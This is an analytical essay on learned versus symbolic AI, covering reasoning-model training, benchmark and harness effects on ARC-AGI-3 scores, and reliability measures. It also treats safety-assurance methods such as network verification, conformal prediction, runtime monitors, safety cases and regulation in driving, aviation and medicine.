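If Sutton is right, a carmaker should spend its money on training instead of on stop-sign rules, because a well-trained planner would hardly ever ignore a sign that the detector had reported. That view is easier to defend now than it was when Marcus wrote his Nautilus essay in 2022. Learned models can now reason through long problems and solve mathematics problems and puzzles on which earlier models scored close to zero.

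### How a model learns to reason

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then turn it into a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, which rewards results. The model writes, say, ten attempts at a maths problem, including the intermediate steps, and a program compares each final answer with the known solution. In a common version, each attempt gets a weight of r − m, where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and m is the average of r over the ten attempts. If three attempts are right, m is 0.3. The training program makes the steps in those three more likely, with a weight of 0.7, and the steps in the other seven less likely, with a weight of −0.3. Although nobody marks the individual steps, habits such as checking a result become more common because they tend to occur in successful attempts.

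If all ten attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method also requires grading answers, which is easy in mathematics and programming but hard for treatment plans.

### The benchmarks that fell

FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. GPT-5 Pro solved 13 percent of Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 38 percent. OpenAI reports 98 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Epoch had corrected the problems in June, so Astra's test was slightly different, but the corrections can hardly explain a 60-point jump.

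Memorisation is a more serious worry, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the solutions to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those 28 and 55 percent of the 20 that Epoch withheld. The difference may be due to chance, but memorisation would produce the opposite pattern. The comparison does not cover Astra.

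Models have also gone beyond problems with known answers. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science that had been open since 1979. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's proof, though no full review by mathematicians was yet on record.

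The fastest rise was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players get no instructions and must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the launch that people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1 percent.

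| Date (2026) | Model | Score with ARC Prize's standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| March | All leading models | Below 1% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The July figure comes from *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize, 2026), the September figure from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize), and the December figure from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

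These percentages depend on how many actions a model takes to solve each level, not only on whether it solves it. On each level a model gets (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1, where h is the number of actions a good human player needed and a is the number the model used. A model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 solves the level but gets only 1 percent for it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games. The early scores therefore made the models look somewhat less capable than they were, and the later scores are also stronger than they appear.

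Size does not account for all of this progress. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best contest entry on ARC-AGI-2, an older test with static puzzles, scored 24 percent in 2025. A year later, the best entry scored 91 percent. Faisal also mentions a network that scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard after training from scratch. It has only 76 million adjustable numbers, slightly more than the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. Faisal credits the year's gains partly to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt during the test, so the contest entries are not pure examples of training alone.

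### Symbols that nobody built in

Astra's notes from the games are good evidence that training can produce something like a symbolic component. The model tracked objects, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand of its own. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", listed, in order, changes to two coloured mechanisms. Another recorded the screen position of each control. In a separate test where Astra could run code, it wrote a maze solver, added programs for combat and moving guards, and then wrote one that compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

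In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of its surroundings. Astra's notes support his view that symbols help, but they also weaken the case for adding symbols by hand, because Astra devised the notation itself. The Othello network described earlier also formed a record of the board that nobody had programmed. Marcus says the key question is how robust the ability is, and a high score on one family of games is not enough to establish that.

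### Two scores for one model

On the same day, ARC Prize published a second score for Astra, 99.9 percent, using the same network with a different harness, the ordinary program around it. In these games, the harness shows the model the current position, carries out the chosen move and determines how much of the past remains visible.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses two further features of OpenAI's service. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises the older part of a long conversation.

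| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the last row, where Astra with its reasoning switched off still beat the best standard run by 34 points. Retained reasoning can't fully explain that lead, because a model that isn't reasoning should have little reasoning to retain. Better access to its earlier moves presumably explains much of it.

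OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut its output to a sixth. OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra later showed the same pattern. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, has self-reported a score of 99.95 percent for Claude Opus 5.

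Astra's adapter only preserves what the model has already seen and thought, so the harness did not solve the games. Some other harnesses do contain solutions. With one that researchers had designed by hand, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game they knew and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet similarly rules out harnesses with knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. Sol had similar settings in July and scored only 38.3 percent, so most of the difference between Sol and Astra probably comes from the models, although the two scores are from different sets of games.

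The 99.9 percent score is therefore a better estimate of what Astra can do, and the 62.7 percent score is better for comparing it with other companies' models. Both scores measure Astra together with some surrounding structure. A hospital's system could therefore become much worse if an engineer shortened the stored history to save money, even if the network stayed the same. The Waymo that drove on after a police officer disappeared from view also seems to have lacked a memory more than an ability to read hand signals. But a memory store contains no knowledge of games, traffic or medicine, so its usefulness does not show that a system needs hand-written knowledge of its task.

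### Why capability is not reliability

A model is capable of a task if it sometimes succeeds, and reliable if it hardly ever fails. GPT-5 Pro, for example, solved six problems in each of two runs on FrontierMath Tier 4. It solved eight different problems in all, but only four of them in both runs.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, expresses capability as a length of time. Its researchers time human experts on software and research tasks, run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put this at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

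The 80 percent horizon is far shorter. In late 2025, METR's estimates for two leading models were as follows:

| | Completed half the time | Completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |

Opus was the more capable model on long tasks but slightly less reliable on shorter ones. Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent, or from even odds to 4 to 1, shortened the tasks Opus could complete by a factor of almost 11. If the same curve continued, odds of 16 to 1 (94 percent) would require tasks of two and a half minutes, and odds of 64 to 1 (98.5 percent) would require tasks of about 14 seconds. Even 98.5 percent would be a poor success rate for stopping at red lights. The extrapolation is rough, because a few faulty tasks could dominate the results at such high success rates.

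These figures are old for this field. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, which raised Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes. The best models have since reached the limit of what the tasks can measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats values above 16 hours as unreliable. The tasks also come from software and research, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean a model could do two days of a doctor's work.

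A newer measure counts only the questions that a model gets right every time. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five attempts. If all the questions were equally hard and the attempts independent, the model's accuracy on a single attempt would be about 91 percent (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62). The figure would be lower if some questions were much harder than others.

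Small error rates add up over a long task. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing is pⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time fails a 100-step task nearly two times in three. If it also corrects nine in ten of its own errors, its effective success rate rises to 99.9 percent per step, and it completes the task 90 percent of the time.

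### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun has used the same formula against language models. He argues that a model that writes one word after another has some chance of going wrong at each word, so a long answer is almost certain to fail. This assumes that errors can't be undone, but reasoning models often correct their own. Claude could not have written its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem if every error had been permanent. The proofs of November 2026 also cast doubt on LeCun's complaint that language models don't invent new solutions, at least in mathematics.

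His objection to text as a source of knowledge is stronger. By his rough estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 million bytes a second through the eyes. That makes about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, so the byte count overstates how much there is to learn from it. Still, long before they can read, children know that a cup falls when they let go of it.

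LeCun wants networks to learn such things from video and other sensor data by predicting what will happen next. Predicting every pixel would waste effort on details like the movement of leaves. In his design, an encoder E turns a scene x into a shorter list of numbers, and a predictor P estimates the list for the next scene x′ after an action a. Training minimises

‖P(E(x), a) − E(x′)‖²

An encoder could bring this error to zero by producing the same numbers for every scene, so training must also keep the numbers informative. To choose an action, the system runs several possible actions through the predictor and takes the one whose predicted outcome is closest to its goal.

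LeCun rejects scaling language models but does not return to hand-written symbols. His predictor takes an action as one of its inputs, which is meant to let it answer Pearl's questions about doing. It would still need data on the results of different actions in similar situations, or it could repeat the mistake about pneumonia patients with asthma.

Learned weather models use a different design, but they are a fair test of the general idea because they predict a physical system's next state from its previous one. FGN supports LeCun's view because it forecasts record heat well without built-in equations. The FourCastNet experiment is evidence against the idea that prediction alone solves the problem of outliers, because copies of the model trained on data without strong cyclones predicted that strong cyclones would weaken.

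### From puzzles to roads and hospitals

Transfer can be weak even from one puzzle to another. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, so it may have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Opus 5's results on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. On a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. This is the kind of failure that Marcus's argument predicts, though one private benchmark is limited evidence.

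Driving and diagnosis are further away. ARC Prize says that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and do not represent the real world. A player can also safely press an unfamiliar button to see what it does, but a car can't safely drive into a flood to find out how deep it is. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found slower progress in self-driving than in software, though METR warns that the data for many of the fields it compared are less robust.

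Training by reward is also harder in medicine and driving than in mathematics, where software can check a proof immediately. A missed breast cancer may take two years to appear, and treatment in the meantime changes the patient's outcome. Developers can use old scans with confirmed diagnoses, which works for common diseases but provides few examples of rare ones. Carmakers can grade driving in a simulator, but a network trained that way will handle floods only as well as the simulator models them.

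Reasoning probably helps most where a system has perceived the scene correctly and has to work out what it means. A better reasoner might infer from a row of cones, a parked lorry and workers in bright jackets that a lane is closed. It would gain little if the camera system had missed the cones. Better reasoning can also hide a fault like that of the general-purpose models that kept much of their score on medical questions without the images. Current models can also misjudge the task. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a commentator's review of GPT-6.2 Astra in thezvi, complains that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to tell what the user wanted.

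Trying again also helps much less than it does with proofs, because no checker can pick out the right answer. Two readings of the same scan would often agree, possibly on the wrong answer. If they differed, a doctor would know that at least one was wrong but would still have to find out which.

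## How can a system be shown safe when its learned parts cannot be fully explained?

A program that checks a mathematical proof covers every case the theorem describes. Nobody has an equivalent check for a network that reads scans or steers a car, because its behaviour depends on millions of weights that no engineer can interpret one by one. Marcus claims that nobody can show such a system to be safe unless it has causal or symbolic parts. Engineers can still try to show safety by proving facts about a small network, measuring how often a larger one errs, or limiting the harm it does when it is wrong.

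### Proofs about a collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network takes the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft and the speeds of both, then scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

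Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network also accepts every distance and angle between the tested ones, so even that many tests can miss an error. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that can prove a statement about a whole range of inputs at once.

The networks consist of units that calculate max(0, z). Each unit is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output of z. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to check. For example, a network with two units might output max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x), where x lies between 0 and 2. The first unit is always on, so we need only two cases to prove that the output never exceeds 2 for any of the infinitely many values of x. If x is below 1, the second unit is on and the output is x + 1 − x = 1. If x is 1 or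 more, the second unit is off and the output is x, which is at most 2.

The 300 units in an ACAS Xu network could be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It searches for an input that would violate the statement, temporarily allowing some units to break the max(0, z) rule and repairing them one at a time. It checks a unit's on and off cases separately only after several repairs have failed. If no violating input exists, the statement holds for the whole range.

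| Statement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| If it is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
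| If the aircraft are far apart vertically, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| If they are far apart vertically and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The failure after "weak left" was a real disagreement with the original table, which retraining was meant to correct. The other 35 failures turned out to be harmless. They came from the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice, which the researchers decided was acceptable, so the statement had been too strict.

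Katz and colleagues also did not prove that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision, which would require a model of how both aircraft move. Their program rounds numbers as it calculates, so its answers are not strictly guaranteed to be correct.

The method works well here partly because the inputs have a clear meaning, so an engineer can write "directly ahead" as a limit on an angle. Nobody can write "contains a tumour" as a limit on pixel brightness. Network size is another obstacle. Even for 41 small networks, proving the statement about a distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours of computing. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the technique to convolutional networks, the type used to analyse mammograms, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still describes complete verification of realistic learned systems as out of reach.

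ACAS Xu is evidence against the strictest form of the assurance claim, because engineers proved useful facts about networks that had no symbolic or causal parts. However, they proved explicit rules, and the networks had learned their advice from a table that people calculated using an explicit model of aircraft encounters.

### Predictions with a known error rate

Conformal prediction replaces a network's single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 80 percent. It does not require looking inside the network. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it assumes nothing about the model and very little about the data. The main assumption is that new cases come from the same population as the cases used to set the error rate.

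Suppose a network divides its confidence between three labels for a chest X-ray: normal, pneumonia and heart failure. The developers take nine patients with known diagnoses who were not in the training data. For each, they record 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label. In order, the scores are

0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.85

For an 80 percent guarantee with n patients, the threshold is the score in position 0.8 × (n + 1). Here that is the eighth score, 0.60. A new patient's set includes every label with a score of 0.60 or less, meaning a probability of at least 40 percent. If the network gives pneumonia 48 percent, heart failure 42 percent and normal 10 percent, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. If it gives normal 93 percent, the set contains only normal.

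The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If all ten patients come from the same population, the score of the new patient's correct label is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight lowest. The guarantee holds even for a very poor network, though its sets of possible labels will often be too large to help a doctor.

The argument fails under distribution shift, because scores from a different hospital may tend to be higher. The invented network described earlier, which relied on a scanner mark, is an extreme example. Suppose it always gave 90 percent probability to the label that matched the mark. Calibrating it at the first hospital for an 85 percent guarantee would then produce one label per patient. That label would be right for 90 percent of patients there but only 50 percent at the second hospital, and nothing in the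 output would reveal the change. Developers can correct for a shift by giving some of the original patients more weight, but only if they know how the new population differs.

The guarantee is also an average over all patients. If 2 percent of them have a rare disease and their sets never include it, the overall rate is still 80 percent if the sets are right for 81.6 percent of everyone else. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that, without further assumptions, no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual kind of case. Conformal prediction therefore does little about the outliers that worry Marcus.

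### Handing difficult cases to a person

When a set contains two diagnoses, it makes sense to ask a doctor. Suppose a network reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. The 200 scans with the lowest confidence go to doctors, and these include 40 of the errors. Of the 800 scans left to the network, only 10 are wrong, or 1.25 percent. If the doctors misread 20 of their 200, the total falls from 50 errors to 30.

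This depends on the network being less confident when it is wrong. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the 200 scans would contain only about 10 of the errors. The network would get 40 of the remaining 800 wrong, which is still 5 percent, and with the same doctors the total number of errors would not fall. The chest X-ray models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested were no more confident when their correct answers depended on the right part of the image, so developers cannot assume that a network will be less confident when it is wrong.

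Someone or something must also be able to take over from the system. A radiologist can look at a doubtful scan the next morning, although people who supervise software can come to trust it too much. A passenger in a driverless taxi cannot take the wheel, so the car needs an automatic fallback.

### Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

The usual design for an automatic fallback is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A capable controller that nobody has proved safe normally runs the system. A simpler controller, which engineers can verify, does something safe but less useful, such as braking to a stop. A runtime monitor selects which controller runs the system. In a car, it might calculate whether the planned path leaves enough room to brake, and switch to the simpler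 controller if it does not.

Runtime assurance is attractive because engineers don't have to explain the learned controller. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes the hope that the safety argument can rest entirely on the monitor that checks the controller, so that a company could retrain its network without repeating the argument. But the paper says a common way of certifying these systems violates the conditions for reusing the argument.

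If a planner makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 hours and the monitor catches 99 percent of these mistakes, one gets through every 10 million hours. This holds only if the monitor catches 99 percent in the situations where the planner actually fails. If engineers measured that rate on artificial faults, such as random steering errors, it may be much lower when fog has hidden a lorry from both the planner and the monitor.

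The earlier calculation for Waymo's validation layer is one case of a general formula. Let b be the share of the planner's failures that fall in a blind spot it shares with the monitor. The monitor catches none of these and 99 percent of the rest, so the average time between failures of the whole system, in hours, is

100,000 / (b + 0.01 × (1 − b))

| Planner failures in a shared blind spot | Hours between system failures |
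|---|---|
| None | 10 million |
| 1% | 5 million |
| 10% | 917,000 |
| 50% | 198,000 |
| All | 100,000 |

A blind spot that covers 1 percent of the planner's failures halves the time between system failures. If it covers 10 percent, perfecting the monitor's logic would hardly help, because the system would still fail once in a million hours.

Testing cannot easily rule out that the planner and monitor fail in the same situations. By the rule of three, engineers would need to see the monitor catch about 300 real failures without a miss to be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of planner failures. If the planner fails once per 100,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours of driving, as much as demonstrating the combined failure rate directly. The monitor reduces the testing needed only if engineers have good reason to think that simulated failures resemble real ones or that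 the two parts fail independently.

False alarms can also cause crashes. If the monitor stops the car unnecessarily once every 100 hours, and one in 100,000 of these stops leads to a crash, there will be one such crash every 10 million hours, which is as often as the monitor misses a real danger in the best case.

The standard defence against shared blind spots is diversity. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate systems remain vulnerable to correlated faults, which are common in learned components, and recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor. Mobileye applies the same idea with its independent subsystems, though fog could still make them fail together.

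A monitor can also check for the wrong thing. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing monitors in driving mainly check for collisions, unsuitable road surfaces and impossible manoeuvres. A path into a closed but empty motorway lane could pass all these checks. The paper's own monitor checks whether a command would take the vehicle into a restricted area, but someone still has to specify that the lane is restricted.

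Monitors are the strongest practical argument for symbolic components, because engineers can inspect a short braking rule and prove it correct. A second network used as the monitor would need its own safety argument.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

None of these methods is enough by itself, so companies combine them in a safety case. The law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on sale. The argument starts from a claim with clear limits, such as "this taxi is acceptably safe on surface streets in Phoenix", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support.

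| Smaller claim | Possible evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The car brakes in time for what it detects | A proof of the braking rule | The road is more slippery than the proof assumes |
| It detects people and vehicles | Road and track tests | An object is unlike any in the tests |
| It avoids conditions it cannot handle | Weather limits and map restrictions | A road floods without warning |
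| The company finds new faults quickly | Incident reports and recorded drives | The fault causes no crash, so nobody reports it |

The third column is the most useful part because the company must write down its assumptions there, so others can challenge them. The main weakness is that the company usually writes the whole case and has an interest in the conclusion. A careful argument can also omit a hazard. A case for Waymo's cars that covered only collisions might have missed the fault that made them pass stopped school buses. The software update that caused the fault would also have made an older case out of date.

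### What standards and regulators ask for

Three standards guide makers of automated cars. UL 4600 calls for a safety case for the whole vehicle and lists hazards and common mistakes it should address, without prescribing a technology. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera cannot distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. It calls for manufacturers to look for conditions that trigger such errors and to reduce the risk from conditions they have not yet found. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, including the choice of training data and the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

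The United Nations has taken a similar approach. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that its vehicle standards forum adopted rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the main requirements: a system for managing safety within the company, tests in simulation and on tracks and roads, a safety case, and monitoring once the cars are in use. A report of an earlier session, posted on GlobalAutoRegs, says the rules rely on these requirements more than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This lets regulators assess very different designs, but it leaves more to the reviewer's judgement.

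In aviation, the European regulator EASA (2026) wants evidence that an AI system performs its function safely within declared limits. Applicants should explain how they chose and labelled the data, show that the model copes with new and unusual inputs, and monitor it in service. EASA warns that placing a human in the loop is not enough. It also says that a tool may need no approval of its own if something else fully and independently checks its output, which is the idea behind a runtime monitor. EASA's detailed specifications, published in November 2025, are still a proposal. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) explains that they prepare the industry for AI that assists people or works with them, so they do not yet cover aircraft that fly themselves.

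In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices that covers a product's whole life, from development to use (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The agency expects developers to describe the model clearly, test it on representative groups of patients, and monitor it for a decline in performance (Hogan Lovells, *AI as health care*). The draft was still not final in October 2026, when finishing it was a top priority for the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

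Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a generative AI device can receive almost any input, so nobody can test every possible input. In a discussion paper, the FDA (2026) therefore considers the more unusual approach of assessing these devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, first with tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, then with evidence from clinical or similar conditions. Patients already trust doctors even though nobody can fully explain their brains. The clinical evidence matters more for a machine than for a doctor, however, because a doctor who passes a radiology exam has almost certainly looked at the images, while GPT-5 answered many image-based questions correctly without them.

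None of these standards, rules and proposals requires a causal or symbolic component. Nuclear power comes closest to requiring one. *GURU* reports that the American nuclear regulator, in a 2024 assessment, expects physics-based models in roles significant for safety. This is easier to ask of a power station than of a hospital because reactor physics is well understood. The absence of a requirement elsewhere is weak evidence that such components are unnecessary, since regulators often avoid prescribing a design. An explicit monitor may still be the easiest way to convince regulators that a system is safe.

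### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should avoid unexplained models in the first place. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) criticises the practice of training a black box and then using a second method to explain it. If the explanation matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model. If it matches in only 90 percent of cases, it is wrong about one decision in ten, and the user does not know which. Rudin wants models people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a points system, and gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision.

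*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same argument in terms close to Marcus's. It argues that machine learning developed on low-stakes tasks such as advertising and handwriting recognition, whereas in high-stakes work even one error may be too many. It also argues that a black box may never be necessary, and criticizes most people for never trying to build a readable alternative. Caruana and colleagues' readable pneumonia model supports this view because it lost no accuracy.

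The strongest objection to requiring readable models is that good ones are much easier to build for tables than for images. Each column in a patient's record already has a meaning, such as age or blood pressure, while a single pixel means nothing by itself. Nobody has shown that a readable model can match the networks in the Swedish and German breast-screening studies. If a readable model found fewer cancers, requiring it could lead to more deaths.

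Defenders of black-box programs can also argue that medicine accepts treatments it cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, and trials can show that a program helps patients even if nobody understands its weights. This argument works well when the program is stable and the patients are like those in the trial. It is weaker when the patients or scanners change, because trial results alone often cannot predict what will happen, and an explanation can help.

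Readers also need enough medical knowledge to spot a dangerous rule, as the case of pneumonia patients with asthma showed. Accepting Rudin's argument does not mean accepting Marcus's, because a points system can be learned entirely from data and contain no causal knowledge.

### "Guaranteed safe" AI

The most ambitious proposal is to prove claims about what happens in the world, not just about a network's output. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers may overlook a serious fault and conditions change. It compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4 percent per decade.

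The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the chance that it does not. For a car, the specification could be a ranked list of driving rules, and the world model would describe the vehicle, other road users and the weather. Monitors would check that the world model's assumptions still held and switch to a backup if they did not.

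The AI can remain a black box. The explicit parts are outside it, in the specification and preferably in a causal world model that experts have checked. This is close to Marcus's assurance claim but does not require the system to reason with symbols.

Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that mathematical proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers used formal methods to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but these covered only faults within the program. He cites an analysis that attributes only about 20 percent of the risk of failure in such missions to software. Medicine is even harder to model, since a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even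 a perfect model would need detailed measurements of each patient.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds gives a shorter version of the objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says the proposal only moves the problem, because its supporters must now convince him that the world model matches reality. He would rather they worked directly on identifying threats.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this and reply that every safety argument relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong in any given second, a proof that covers one hour gives only about 70 percent confidence (0.9999³⁶⁰⁰). At one in a million, the figure is 99.6 percent. But somebody has to estimate that chance, which is hardest for events nobody has thought of.

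They also suggest that a model need not predict exactly what people will do, since the proof can cover a range of possible behaviour. Mobileye's formula for a safe following distance, for example, assumes only a limit on how hard the car in front can brake. But the range has to be narrow enough to be useful, because a proof that allowed for every possible action by every pedestrian would probably keep a car from moving at all.

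The objection is therefore much stronger for some tasks than for others. One of the paper's examples is a diagnostic system with a world model of the human body, and such a model is far beyond current science. Other examples are narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers could check each order against a list of forbidden sequences without simulating a human body, though the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.
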